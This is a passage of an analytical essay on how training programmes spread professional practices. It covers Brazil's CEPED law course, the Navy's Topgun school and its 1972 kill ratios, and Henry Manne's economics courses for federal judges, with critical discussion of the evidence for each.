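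CEPED stayed small. Henry Steiner, who taught at Harvard and spent 18 months at CEPED as a Ford Foundation consultant, recalls in *A Half Century Later* that its students were "a modest number" of recent law graduates. They had to leave their jobs for a year, so the course probably favoured people whose employers already thought well of them.

### How the case method worked

Harvard Law School introduced the case method in the 1870s. Students read court decisions before class, and the professor questioned them until they had worked out the legal principles for themselves. This suited American law, which judges develop largely through their decisions. Brazilian law rests mainly on written codes, and professors there usually taught it by lecturing on them. Many students listened passively and crammed from poor notes before the examination.

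Dantas had argued that the method did not depend on the American system of precedent, since lawyers everywhere have to reason about disputes. CEPED therefore adapted it. Alfredo Lamy Filho, who had taught the course for about two years, explained how it worked in *Crise no ensino jurídico* ("Crisis in Legal Education"). The professor planned every class and handed out materials, which could include a short introduction to the legal doctrine, imaginary problems, court rulings or lawyers' opinions, and questions for debate. A class on company law might start with a family firm that wants to raise money by selling shares but does not want outsiders to run it. Students studied the problem beforehand and argued about it in class. The professor steered the discussion, filled in missing facts and helped them see which facts had legal consequences. In Dantas's scheme, they would finish by comparing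 the solution with its alternatives.

The course also included role playing and economics. Mario Henrique Simonsen, later Brazil's finance minister, taught the first economics class. In a March 1967 report to the Ford Foundation, Trubek and Peter Bell claimed that Brazilian law students were preparing regularly for class for perhaps the first time in the country's history. Trubek was not a neutral judge, because he had started the project and wanted its funding to continue.

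He later admitted that Americans had taken too much credit. CEPED's Brazilian teachers had already tried out many of the ideas in seminars and in courses that law offices ran for their own staff, especially at the Canadian-owned power company in Rio. They did not correct the Americans, because they wanted to keep the grants.

### Why law faculties did not copy it

Lamy Filho described several obstacles to the method. Preparing good materials was the hardest part and took a lot of time, which almost no law professors could spare for teaching. The official curriculum forced them to rush through every branch of law. The growing number of new law schools could not find enough good teachers, and many held classes in the evening for students who arrived tired from work. He thought the method would need full-time professors on decent salaries, and staff and equipment to produce the materials.

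Foreign donors paid these costs for CEPED. An ordinary faculty would have had to find the money itself, for a change that many of its professors did not want. Pedro Fortes (2019), in *A institucionalização da educação e da pesquisa jurídica*, also reports that traditional academics and the military government resisted the project because it threatened established hierarchies.

USAID was cutting its spending in Brazil by the early 1970s, and CEPED had less support inside the mission after Trubek left for Yale. The Ford Foundation still had money set aside, but would continue its support only if CEPED tried to change the existing law schools directly. The Brazilian team refused, Ford withdrew, and CEPED closed. Fortes dates the course from 1967 to 1972, while Legal History Blog's *Trubek on Reforming Legal Education* (2011) puts the end of the project in 1973.

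Both sides had a reasonable case. Ford could see that a separate course might run for decades without changing how most Brazilian students learned law. The team knew the law schools and the government better, and a direct attempt to reform the schools could have failed or drawn the attention of the military. CEPED could teach as it liked by staying outside the faculties, but it gave up the posts from which its graduates could have trained other teachers.

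### Trubek and Galanter's critique

CEPED was part of the law and development movement, a wider American effort to help poorer countries by modernising their legal systems. At Yale, Trubek ran a research programme on law and modernisation with another million dollars from USAID. His students attacked its premises. One of them, Duncan Kennedy, brought in a history of Burma under British rule. The British had introduced modern property and contract law there. The new law helped rice exports grow, but it favoured British investors and Indian moneylenders and ruined many Burmese peasants.

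In 1974 Trubek and Marc Galanter, a specialist on Indian law who had been a fellow of the Yale programme, published *Scholars in Self-Estrangement*. They called the movement's beliefs "liberal legalism" and argued that they rested on an idealised picture of the United States. The movement had assumed that better legal institutions would bring about social and economic change, and that the change would be good because law would restrain arbitrary government, treat citizens more equally and give them more say. At the same time, it expected law to make government planners more effective.

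Trubek and Galanter thought each assumption could fail. New laws might have little effect on how people lived. If they did, they could deepen inequality or restrict freedom. The second danger is easy to see under a dictatorship, where a lawyer who is good at getting round legal obstacles can do so for the government as well as for a development bank. They included themselves in the criticism, since both had worked in the field.

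Their argument is compatible with CEPED having taught well, since students can learn more from a well-run discussion than from a lecture under any government. But the American sponsors had little evidence for treating success in the classroom as a step towards a freer and more prosperous society.

### What CEPED's graduates did later

According to Fortes, Lamy Filho claimed as early as 1972 that former students were taking the new approach into universities, law offices, companies and government. Trubek writes that the course trained people who went on to important careers in law, government and academia. Neither reports what share of students went on to teaching posts, which would matter most for the spread of the method.

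CEPED's clearest later effect was at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, which opened law schools in Rio and São Paulo about thirty years after CEPED closed. The plan for the Rio school cited CEPED's experience. The school's professors had to choose cases and readings and put them online before the school year began, and students had to come to class ready to discuss them. In *CEPED*, Gabriel Lacerda reports that between 2009 and 2011 researchers at the foundation interviewed people who had worked at CEPED and collected written statements from former students. He concluded that the new schools had discussed CEPED's ideas again and adopted most of them.

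These assessments come from people close to the institutions. Fortes taught at the Rio school, and Trubek later held a fellowship at the one in São Paulo. A new law school also has reason to claim a distinguished predecessor. The founders could have taken the same ideas from Dantas's published lecture, and Joaquim Falcão, the first head of the Rio school, had used case studies while teaching at another university from 1984. CEPED's alumni and records probably made the new schools easier to design, but Brazil might have developed similar schools without them.

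Brazil also opened its economy in the 1990s, and companies then needed far more lawyers who could handle complex business deals. CEPED had taught these skills a generation before many employers wanted them. *Legal Education in Emerging Economies*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes how Brazil and India changed legal education to supply these lawyers.

### Why the results differed

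The Chileans controlled a faculty, which mattered more than the size of either programme. In terms of the first section's model, they raised both the share of graduates who taught and the number of people each trained. When the agreement with Chicago ended, the Catholic University still had students and salaried professors. Most of CEPED's students went back to their employers. Any who taught in a law school had to work under colleagues who preferred lectures, and once CEPED closed, no institution remained to train the next group.

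The Chilean programme also had steadier funding. American funds lasted about nine years, long enough for the first graduates to return and take over the school, and Chilean businessmen then helped keep the group together. CEPED depended on two foreign donors that withdrew at nearly the same time. Muehlhauser argues that decades of investment in free-market ideas worked partly because those ideas suited rich companies and their owners. The Chilean economists had such allies, including two business conglomerates that stood to gain from a more open economy. Better law teaching had no obvious benefit for anyone with that much money.

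Brazil's rulers had a use for some of what CEPED taught. In 1965, with help from an American securities official, they had passed a law to create a modern share market, which would need business lawyers. But they did not want to upset the law faculties. Pinochet's government, by contrast, needed a complete economic policy and people to run it, and the Chicago group could supply both.

The rewards followed from this demand. After 1973, a young Chilean economist who used the Chicago approach could hope for a job in a ministry or with a friendly conglomerate. A Brazilian lawyer could probably earn more in business practice after a year at CEPED, but a professor who spent weekends preparing cases could expect little reward. CEPED's graduates therefore had much more reason to use what they had learned than to teach it.

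The Chileans had no public authority when they finished their training, unlike the American federal judges to whom Henry Manne later taught economics. They were a dormant cohort, a group that keeps a way of working alive for years and gains influence only when power changes hands. Their faculty gave them new recruits while they waited, and *El Ladrillo* let them act quickly when the chance came. CEPED's alumni had neither, so when conditions became favourable in the 1990s, the Getulio Vargas Foundation had to build the schools almost from scratch. Groups whose chance never came leave few histories, so the Chilean case does not show that a reformer need only train people and wait.

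### Adoption by force

When a standard is adopted through political coercion, its adoption does not show that it is sound or that the profession consented to it. Pinochet's government carried out the Chicago programme while suppressing opposition, so economists who disagreed could not contest it freely. They could not read *El Ladrillo* until almost two decades after the coup. The number of ministries that Chicago graduates ran therefore reflects their power, and is very weak evidence of how many Chilean economists found their arguments convincing.

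The licensing laws that spread the Hopkins standard were also coercive, but American doctors and school owners could lobby against them, challenge them in court and help to vote out the politicians who passed them.

Better evidence of consent in Chile comes from after 1990, when elected governments chose to keep many of the reforms. Even this is hard to interpret, because Pinochet's constitution was still in force and private pension funds and schools had millions of customers, so reversal would have been difficult even for a government that wanted it. In October 2019 more than a million Chileans protested against inequality and the privileges of the elite, and some painted "Bye, Chicago" on the walls. An elected convention then drafted a new constitution, but voters rejected it in 2022. In 2023 they also rejected a second draft, written by a more conservative council.

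## The US Navy Fighter Weapons School

The US Navy opened its Fighter Weapons School, better known as Topgun, in California in March 1969 because its fighter crews had done badly over North Vietnam. Students returned to their units after a few weeks, and the school expected them to train their colleagues there. Most of the Brazilian lawyers who took the CEPED course, by contrast, went back to employers who did not need them to teach. Navy crews did much better when the fighting resumed in 1972, and the school usually gets the credit.

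### What had gone wrong

Between 1965 and 1968, Navy aircraft shot down 34 North Vietnamese aircraft and lost 14 in air combat, a ratio of 2.4 to 1, according to *A Memorable Day* by Baranek (2025), a former instructor at the school. This alarmed the Navy because American fighters had managed about 10 to 1 in the Korean War. The comparison was unfair, as the former defence analyst William Sayers explains in a 2018 article for HistoryNet. The Korean figure covers only the best American fighter, mostly on offensive missions, whereas the Vietnam figures count every American aircraft shot down by an enemy fighter, including a rescue helicopter.

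In July 1968 the head of the Navy told Captain Frank Ault, who had commanded an aircraft carrier off Vietnam, to examine how the service bought, maintained and used its air-to-air missiles. The resulting *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (Naval Air Systems Command, 1969) soon became known as the Ault Report. American crews had fired almost 600 missiles in combat since June 1965 and could expect about one kill for every ten attempts.

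Ault's team found no single cause. The main missiles were the Sidewinder, which homes on heat, and the more complicated Sparrow, which follows radar reflections from the target. Engineers had designed both to hit large bombers flying straight at high altitude, but crews were firing them at small fighters turning hard near the ground. Sending a faulty Sparrow guidance unit home for repair and getting it back took nine months or more. The report also warned that "missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs", because deck crews who handled both did not always take enough care with the missiles.

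For the Sparrow, the report estimated how often each stage of a shot succeeded:

| Stage | New missiles in tests | Training shots in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile and its control system work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew fires correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Whole shot succeeds | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The last row is the product of the others, so the table also shows roughly what better training could achieve. If crews in combat had fired as correctly as they did in training, the success rate would have risen from 13 to 18 per cent. If the missile and its control system had worked as well as new ones did in tests, the rate would have risen to 27 per cent. Faulty equipment was therefore the larger problem for the Sparrow, although the table leaves out other things good crews do, such as getting into position to fire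 and avoiding being shot down.

The report still found serious faults in training. Navy squadrons had repeatedly gone to war with aircraft that had never fired a missile. On a test range that recorded their movements, experienced fighter pilots took about half of their simulated shots from positions where the missile could not have hit. The Navy's knowledge of air fighting had faded since its gunnery school closed in 1960. The review team made 15 recommendations on aircrew training alone, including a new school at Miramar, the naval air station near San Diego, where officers had already drawn up plans for one. The whole programme of repairs and reforms would have cost about $62.5 million to start.

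### Four weeks at Miramar

According to Barrett Tillman's 2019 history for HistoryNet, Dan Pedersen, a 33-year-old pilot, had about three months to set up the school inside an existing training squadron. It had no building, budget or aircraft of its own. One of his instructors got a construction crew to move an unused trailer to the base in return for a case of whiskey. Pedersen chose four pilots and four radar intercept officers, who operated the radar from the seat behind the pilot in an F-4 Phantom. Each became the school's expert on a subject, such as the Sparrow missile or aerodynamics. They rehearsed their lectures in front of one another in sessions they called "murder boards" because the criticism was so harsh.

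Some of what the instructors taught came from unofficial practice. The Washington Times (2019), drawing on Pedersen's memoir, describes Navy pilots meeting off San Diego for unauthorised dogfights. The instructors also flew the Phantom to the edge of losing control to find out what it could do, then wrote their own tactics manual.

The first class had four pilots and four radar intercept officers and lasted four weeks, according to Combat Aircraft's *TOPGUN through ages*. Squadrons were supposed to send their best crews, but History Hit's *Topgun* says commanders were at first reluctant to lose good pilots to a course nobody had heard of.

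Navy Phantom crews had mostly practised against other Phantoms, but the new school made them fight aircraft that flew more like the enemy's. The small A-4 Skyhawk stood in for the MiG-17, a slow fighter that turned tightly. According to a post on a military aviators' forum, *USAF Fighter Weapons School*, borrowed Air Force jets stood in for the faster MiG-21. A pilot could read in a manual that a Phantom should not try to out-turn a MiG-17, but at the school he could make that mistake against a Skyhawk, lose, and have the reason explained to him an hour later.

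After each flight the instructors took the students through every turn and shot. Until 1975 they worked from hurried notes, memory and sometimes garbled tapes. That year a range near Yuma, Arizona, began to track the aircraft and send the data to Miramar, where crews could replay a fight from several angles and check whether each missile would have hit. The replays settled many arguments about who had won. Crews did not have them during the war, although accounts of the school often suggest they did, so replays cannot explain the results of 1972.

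A graduate then went back to his squadron as its training officer. In the first section's model, this brought *a*, the share of graduates who teach, close to 1, and squadron size set *k*, the number each could teach. Chicago's economists needed years to win control of a faculty in Santiago, but a Navy graduate had pupils as soon as he returned.

### The results of 1972

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in late 1968, and its fighters met few enemies there until 1972. *Realistic Training Fades As Key to Future Forces* (2008) reports that more than 200 naval aviators had taken the school's course by mid-1972, and that Navy Phantoms shot down 24 MiGs for two losses between January 1972 and January 1973. It also quotes an analyst, Watts, who thought comparing the two periods of fighting was as close to a controlled experiment as real combat allows.

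The Air Force flew the Phantom too, and did not set up an equivalent course during the bombing halt, so writers often use it as the comparison group. These are the counts from Baranek, Sayers and *Realistic Training Fades As Key to Future Forces*:

| Service and period | Enemy aircraft shot down | Own aircraft lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, 1965–68 | 34 | 14 | 2.4 |
| Navy, January 1972–January 1973 | 24 | 2 | 12.0 |
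| Air Force, 1965–68 | about 76 | about 34 | 2.2 |
| Air Force fighters, June–July 1972 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Air Force, August 1972–January 1973 | 26 | 6 | 4.3 |

The Air Force's first row is Baranek's totals for all American aircraft minus the Navy's. Other sources give slightly different numbers. For the whole war, Air Force Magazine's *Against the MiGs in Vietnam* (2019) counts 196 MiGs for 83 American losses, while Sayers counts 193 for 76.

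The case for the school looks strong, because the two services started at about the same level and only the Navy, which changed its training, improved at once. But the Navy's ratio for 1972 depends on only two losses, and a third would have cut it from 12:1 to 8:1. Published figures range from 6:1, in Balloons to Drones' *Making a MiG-Killer*, to 13:1. Tillman says that the familiar 12:1 leaves out the Marine Corps, whose pilots also attended the school, and that the true ratio was nearly 9:1.

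Sayers counts 56 Navy victories and 12 losses in the whole war. His figures imply about 30 victories and nine losses before the school opened, and 26 victories and three losses afterwards, so the ratio rose from 3.3 to 8.7. The choice of source greatly affects how easily luck could explain the rise. If the Navy's chance of winning a fight had never changed, an exact test for small samples puts the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the table at about 4 per cent. With Sayers's figures, the probability is about 21 per cent.

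Even these percentages overstate the strength of the evidence, because the fights were not independent. The Navy scored eight of its victories on a single day, 10 May 1972, when one of its crews became the first American aces of the war by reaching five victories. A few exceptional crews can account for much of a total this small.

### Other explanations

Radar best explains the gap between the services. Navy aircraft approached from the sea, mostly to attack targets near the coast, and ships in the gulf could warn them about MiGs. Most Air Force strikes came overland from Thailand. The North Vietnamese could track them for much of the way and send MiG-21s up behind them, while American radar covered the route poorly or not at all. Skill at dogfighting could not help crews who were unaware of an attack, and Sayers reports that 81 per cent of the American aircraft lost in air combat had crews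 who noticed the attack too late or never saw it.

In August 1972 the Air Force opened a control centre in Thailand, called Teaball, that combined intelligence from several sources and radioed warnings to its crews. From then on, its fighters on patrol against MiGs shot down 15 and lost one, a recovery the Air Force made without a school like Topgun. Sayers, a former Air Force officer, concludes that the Air Force did about as well as the Navy once it had similar warning. His comparison has the same weakness as the Navy's, since it rests on a single loss and on crews who had already been fighting for months.

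However, Navy crews had had good radar warning since the beginning of the war. Their radar warning and safer routes help explain why they did better than the Air Force in 1972, but not why they did better than they had before 1968.

A change of opponent could explain part of that improvement. Seven of the eight aircraft the Navy shot down on 10 May were MiG-17s, which North Vietnam then largely withdrew from combat. After that day the Navy scored only 11 more victories for three losses, a ratio of 3.7 to 1, hardly better than the 3.3 to 1 that Sayers's totals imply for the years before the school existed. Later crews mostly fought the faster MiG-21, so a similar ratio might still reflect greater skill. But the famous figure depends heavily on the first five months of 1972, when North Vietnamese pilots chose to fight the Americans directly.

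The Air Force had benefited from the same choice five years earlier. From January to July 1967, its fighters on air-to-air missions shot down 29 MiGs and lost two, a better ratio than the Navy's in 1972. A historian who looked only at those seven months might have concluded that Air Force training was excellent.

The missiles had also improved. In a shorter article for HistoryNet, Baranek credits solid-state electronics and other advances with making them much more reliable after the Ault Report. He doesn't say how many of the 1972 victories this explains, but the report's table suggests it could be a large share.

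The school probably helped. Its crews had practised against realistic opponents and knew better when a missile could hit, two areas where the report had found weaknesses. But the Navy changed its missiles and its training during the same four years, then fought in a different phase of the war. The numbers are far too small to separate these effects, so the whole rise from 2.4 to 12 can't be credited to the school.

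### Graduates and the crews they taught

If the design worked as planned, squadron mates who had never been to Miramar should also have done better. Graduates won their first victory in March 1970, when two members of the first class shot down a MiG-21. TopgunBio's *Topgun in the Mid-1980s* claims that graduates scored most of the Navy's victories in 1972 but gives no count. *TOPGUN Turns 50*, published by CNA, a research organisation that has long supplied analysts to the school, credits "graduates and their students" together. Neither source shows how much crews taught only by a returning colleague improved.

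Even an exact count of graduates' victories would be hard to interpret, because squadrons sent their best crews. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's 1986 article *Topgun Getting It Right*, 4 per cent of pilots scored 40 per cent of the victories in the Second World War. Some of the crews who did well in 1972 would surely have done well without the course.

A fairer test would compare squadrons that had a graduate with squadrons that did not, and allow for how often each met MiGs. HistoryCentral reproduces a Navy list of the 24 aircraft that Navy and Marine crews shot down in 1972. Three of the ten squadrons on the list account for 16 of them. Those three may have learned the most from the school, or they may just have been on duty when the MiGs appeared.

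The watchdog group POGO raises a different objection in *Reforming America's Overhyped Airpower*, which says that the school taught tactics the Air Force had developed a dozen years earlier. If that is right, the school deserves less credit for the tactics, but the case for its design is stronger. The tactics had existed since the 1950s, yet many Navy crews had not learned them. As with Collins's laser builders, a written account from elsewhere was apparently not enough to pass on the skill.

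### What the other services copied

The Air Force later created Red Flag, an exercise at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada where crews fly practice missions against aircraft and ground defences that imitate the enemy's. The Army opened a training centre at Fort Irwin in California, and the Marine Corps opened another at Twentynine Palms. The Navy and the Air Force also set up permanent adversary squadrons, whose pilots specialise in playing the enemy.

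These programmes mostly copied the school's use of realistic opponents. Red Flag puts whole units through the exercise, so it depends much less on one graduate teaching the rest. It reaches more people directly, but each unit has to keep coming back.

The Navy kept the original design but lengthened the course to five weeks by the 1980s and later to six. The school now trains Strike Fighter Tactics Instructors. According to the Department of War, it has about 35 instructors, most of whom stay for about three years, and 90 to 95 per cent of its students pass.

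### One employer and quick feedback

The Navy could spread a practice this way because it employed everyone involved. It could order a squadron to release a crew, and the squadron would get the same crew back, better trained. A fighter pilot who taught his squadron mates was making his own next mission safer, whereas a surgeon in Halsted's day risked training a competitor, and the Navy's nuclear engineers could take their skills to civilian power companies. Squadrons also had no commercial secrets to protect from one another. A company that lends its best people to a school shared with its competitors may lose them to a rival, and may not want them to discuss their work there.

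Pilots also found out quickly whether they had learned anything. A practice dogfight lasts minutes, and the loser can try again the next day. A junior officer back from Miramar could convince a sceptical colleague by beating him in the air. Surgeons, by contrast, took most of a century to learn that the radical mastectomy did not help their patients live longer.

Despite these advantages, the school's staff had decided by 1985 that their reliance on training officers was failing, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, which supports the reforms that followed. Aircraft and weapons had become so complicated that no young aviator could absorb the whole course and pass it on. Each of the school's instructors needed months to prepare lectures on one speciality, but a graduate was supposed to teach them all. Many graduates also complained that their commanders did not support what they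 had brought back. Some commanders did not know what the graduates could do, and others would not use them properly. In the first section's terms, *a* was still high, but *f*, the share of pupils who keep to the standard, had fallen.

Quick feedback had also taught crews only what the exercises tested. Fighter crews often trained without any bombers to protect, real or imaginary, so they got little practice at the decisions they would face in a raid. The Navy's strike on Lebanon in December 1983 failed partly because of poor tactics and training. The Navy then founded a separate school for planning such attacks.

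Topgun's staff responded by teaching more people themselves. They enlarged classes from eight crews to 12 and cut them from six a year to five, which raised the yearly total from 48 crews to 60 and left five weeks free for work with the fleet. They began giving nine of their most important lectures directly to squadrons. They also contributed a week of instruction for senior officers, including future squadron commanders, so that superiors would know what Topgun graduates had learned and how to use them.

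## The Manne economics courses for American federal judges

American federal judges hold office for life, so nobody had to find posts for those who took Henry Manne's economics course. From 1976, Manne brought sitting judges to a beachside hotel for two or three weeks of lectures, after which they returned to courts where their decisions already had the force of law. He only had to persuade the judges themselves, whereas Topgun's influence depended on squadrons listening to their returning crews.

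The course also left much better evidence than the other historical cases. Judges publish their reasons, courts mostly assign them cases at random, and the organisers recorded who attended and when. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2026), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, used these records to test whether judges decided cases differently after the course. The October 2024 manuscript (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2024) gives the results in detail.

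### Economics for judges

Manne belonged to the law and economics movement, which judges legal rules by their costs and benefits. In accident law, for example, the movement holds that a company should take a precaution only if it costs less than the expected loss, which is the probability of the accident times the loss the accident would cause. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a $50,000 loss, the company should spend no more than $500 to prevent it. In criminal law, the expected penalty is the penalty times the chance of being caught, so a harsher sentence can make up for poor detection.

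Federal judges had many chances to use such ideas. District judges run trials and sentence offenders. Circuit judges hear appeals in panels of three, and their published decisions bind later judges in the same region. The Supreme Court reviews so few of these decisions that the circuit court's ruling is almost always final.

The Law and Economics Center, which Manne founded at the University of Miami in 1974, ran the course once or twice a year until 1998. Classes had about 20 judges. A *New York Times* reporter described 19 judges working six days a week for three weeks, from nine in the morning until as late as ten at night, and covering about a semester of college economics. Later courses were shorter but lasted at least two weeks. The judges studied supply and demand, property rights, contracts, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended,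 and by the end of the decade almost half had.

Few busy judges would have read the course's textbooks at home. The course gave them time to study, company, and well-known teachers, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. It also paid all their expenses and let them bring their families.

### Who paid, and who taught what

Large companies and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. Manne recalled asking eleven major corporations for $10,000 each, in a letter that he "related heavily to antitrust", the law against monopolies and price-fixing. Ten paid within a few weeks and the eleventh soon after. Donors later included Exxon, General Motors and Procter & Gamble. In 1980 a *Washington Post* reporter pointed out that the course's 105 corporate contributors nearly always had a case before some federal judge, so any judge who attended might later rule on a company that had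 helped pay for the trip.

Manne invited every federal judge and admitted them in the order they applied, partly so that nobody could accuse him of recruiting the judges a donor wanted to reach. This rule protected individual cases from donor influence fairly well, but it did not address the broader worry that companies were paying to change how judges in general thought about business.

The list of teachers looked politically balanced, but George Priest, a law professor who often taught on the course, said that Manne kept the liberal economists away from the subjects where their views would have mattered. In his words, "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". According to Henry Butler, a former director, Samuelson usually talked about personal investment and Orley Ashenfelter about predicting wine quality from the weather. Friedman always began with the case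 for legalising recreational drugs.

The conservative teachers dealt with subjects closer to the judges' work. Armen Alchian asked one class to imagine a capsule that would clean all the air in Los Angeles. He said he would refuse to crush it, because rents would rise by $20 a month and poor Black tenants, who were already used to bad air, would lose their discount. Economists generally accept that rents can reflect air quality. But whether the tenants would be worse off depends on how much they value their health and how far rents would rise, and Alchian assumed both.

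Donors could shape the courses without dictating the teachers or topics, by supporting an organiser whose views they liked and letting him choose both. Those choices can bias a course even if every lecture in it is sound.

### Comparing the same judge before and after

Judges who attended the courses were somewhat more likely to be Republican appointees than judges who never did, and they used more economic language even before they went. Ash and colleagues therefore left the judges who never attended out of their main analysis. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, and used judges who attended in other years to estimate what would have happened without it.

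Suppose two judges on the same court each vote against a government agency in 60 per cent of cases. The first attends in 1980, and her rate rises to 75 per cent over the next few years. The second does not attend until 1986, and in the same years his rate rises to 65 per cent. The estimated effect of the course is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. With many judges, the calculation becomes a regression:

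outcome = judge's usual level + level for that court and year + *γ* × attended + other factors

Here "attended" is 1 if the judge has already taken the course and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is the effect of the course. The first term removes lasting differences between judges, such as party or upbringing. The second removes anything that affected the whole court that year, such as a new Supreme Court ruling. Judges on the same court receive cases at random, so those who have taken the course should get the same mix of cases as those who have not.

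The method still works only if the year a judge attended is unrelated to changes in the judge's views. A judge who was becoming more conservative might have signed up for that reason, and the method would then wrongly attribute to the course a change already under way. First-come admission makes this less likely. From 1977 until the late 1980s more judges applied than the course could take, and late applicants had to wait for another session, so equally interested judges attended in different years. Republican appointees were also no more likely to attend early than Democratic ones, although older judges were.

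To find out who had attended the courses, the researchers combined a list Butler had published with the centre's annual reports and information from George Mason University, which later housed the centre. The Intercept (2018) describes how they matched the attendance records to court decisions. The circuit data cover about 200,000 published cases from 1970 to 2005, and the district data cover about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003.

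### What changed after the course

Measuring economic language was difficult because few opinions contain terms such as "externality" or "transaction costs". The researchers used word embeddings, a technique in which a computer learns which words appear in similar contexts across a large body of text. An opinion scored highly if its words were close in meaning to those on a list of law and economics terms. The measure is imperfect, as one of the highest-scoring sentences in a large sample was about whether a worker's health had suffered enough to deserve compensation, a question that involves little economics.

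The table shows the main estimates, which cover the six years before and after attendance for circuit judges and about five for district judges. The 95 per cent intervals use the standard errors in the manuscript. The last two columns show the estimates if every case counts equally, or if the comparison adds judges who never attended and covers all years.

| Outcome | Main estimate | 95% interval | Every case counts equally | All judges and years |
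|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic language (standard deviations) | +0.36 | 0.10 to 0.61 | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies (percentage points) | +16 | 3 to 29 | −1 | +10 |
| Convicted offenders sent to prison (percentage points) | +6 | 1 to 12 | +7 | +4 |
| Length of sentence | +20% | 0% to 43% | +20% | +9% |

The course's effect on judges' language was strongest before 1987, at almost half a standard deviation, and later faded, probably because younger judges were learning the same ideas in law school and other judges could find them in articles, briefs and colleagues' opinions. Antonin Scalia, for example, never took the course but used cost-benefit reasoning in a 1985 opinion on car safety. The course probably gave judges this vocabulary some years before they would have picked it up elsewhere.

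The result for regulatory agencies is more fragile than the headline figure suggests. The main estimate gives each judge the same weight in each year, however many cases the judge heard. When every vote counts equally, the effect disappears. Ash and colleagues attribute this partly to lower caseloads in the early years, when the course had more influence, and an effect of about 12 points remains when they only trim the largest weights. The size of the effect is also hard to take literally, because the average rate of votes against these agencies in their summary table is 87 per cent. That leaves room for a rise of only 13 points unless attenders started well below the average.

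In the three years before they attended, judges had also started to change how often they voted against the agencies. The effect remains after several changes to the analysis that remove this earlier trend, but the researchers accept that some judges may already have been growing more conservative.

The sentencing result is the most consistent across versions of the analysis. District judges sent about 44 per cent of convicted offenders to prison on average, so a rise of six percentage points is substantial. The effect on sentence length is less certain. When all years are included, it shrinks to about 8 per cent and is no longer statistically significant. Mandatory guidelines limited how far judges could vary the length of a sentence.

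The sentencing data begin in 1992, after the years when judges had to wait for a place, so the best argument for treating the date of attendance as accidental does not apply to them. The researchers found no sign that sentencing was changing before judges attended, but a stricter test that allows for nonlinear trends could not rule out that something other than the course caused the rise.

They also used a small sample of circuit cases that other scholars had classified as liberal or conservative. Conservative votes in labour and regulation cases rose by 30 percentage points in the first six years, but by only 5 points over judges' whole careers, which is not statistically different from zero. From that 5-point effect and the 40 per cent of circuit judges who attended, Ash and colleagues calculate that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s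 and the early 2000s (0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, out of a total rise of 0.2). This estimate could easily be due to chance, because it depends on the 5-point effect.

The evidence is weakest on antitrust, the subject Manne had used to raise money. The data included only 313 antitrust votes from the years around judges' attendance, and the estimates pointed in both directions. It is therefore unclear from these data whether donors got the gentler antitrust rulings they may have hoped for.

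### Did the ideas reach other judges?

In a working paper with the same title as the article, Chen, Ash and Naidu (2022) reported that judges who attended the course passed its ideas to colleagues who had not. Judges who had never taken the course used more economic language in later opinions after being randomly assigned to a panel with someone who had. Such spread would make the course's influence much greater than its effect on attendees alone.

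Random panels matter because colleagues usually resemble one another for reasons unrelated to influence. If judges could choose whom to sit with, those who already liked economics might choose colleagues who had studied it, and their opinions would look similar even if nobody had learned anything. When a computer assigns panels at random, judges who sit with a judge who attended the course should be no different, on average, from judges on the same court who don't. If the first group later writes more like economists, the shared panel is a plausible cause. Researchers have to look at later cases because the judge who attended may have helped edit the opinion in the shared one.

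The published article no longer makes the claim. Its abstract omits it, and in the manuscript Ash and colleagues report "little evidence of spillovers". They tested whether judges changed as more of their colleagues on the same court took the course, and found no clear effect on language or on votes about agencies. They also looked for influence within the three-judge panels and found none.

These tests are too imprecise to show that nothing spread. For judges who never attended, moving from a court where no colleague had taken the course to one where all had would increase economic language by an estimated 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.10 to 0.36. Influence within panels is also hard to detect when almost every judge has been exposed to it. On a court of 14 judges, which is about the average size, if five have attended, a judge who has not attended has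 a 64 per cent chance of sitting with at least one of them on any panel. After five panels the chance is above 99 per cent, so the court soon has hardly any unexposed judges for comparison.

In 1981 Irving Kaufman, who had not taken the Manne course, wrote an appeals court opinion in a telephone monopoly case that explained marginal cost at length. Charles Brieant, who sat on the panel with him, had taken the course in 1979 and may have influenced him. But the opinion mentions a well-known 1975 article on the same subject, and Kaufman could have learned the economics from that or from the lawyers.

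Judges could also use precedent to spread what they had learned, without having to persuade colleagues. By 2005, those who had taken the course had written the main opinion in 28,720 circuit cases, and later circuit opinions cited these more than 300,000 times. Most of those opinions would have existed without the course, though, and courts elsewhere did not cite judges more often after they attended. The figures therefore measure the judges' authority, not how much of the course's economics other judges took from them.

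### A method or a political outlook

Butler used to tell judges at the end of the course that if they were doing their job properly, "there really should not be many different results in your cases", only a better understanding of the law. But the centre's annual report for 1982 quoted an appeal judge who said that half of his recent cases had turned, at least in part, on an issue he felt better able to decide because of the course.

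Many judges defended the course as training in a method. Robert Carter, a district judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he credited Manne with teaching him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a Democratic appointee to the Supreme Court, thanked Manne for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". Their praise is good evidence that the course was more than propaganda, but it cannot show how the course affected their rulings, since people are often unaware of what has influenced them.

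The language results only partly support the idea that judges learned a method. After the course, judges used more economic concepts but no more statistical language, and possibly less. They seem to have learned to consider what a rule would cost, but not much about how to measure that cost. Regression may have become less mysterious to Ginsburg, but there is no sign that judges in general began to use such tools.

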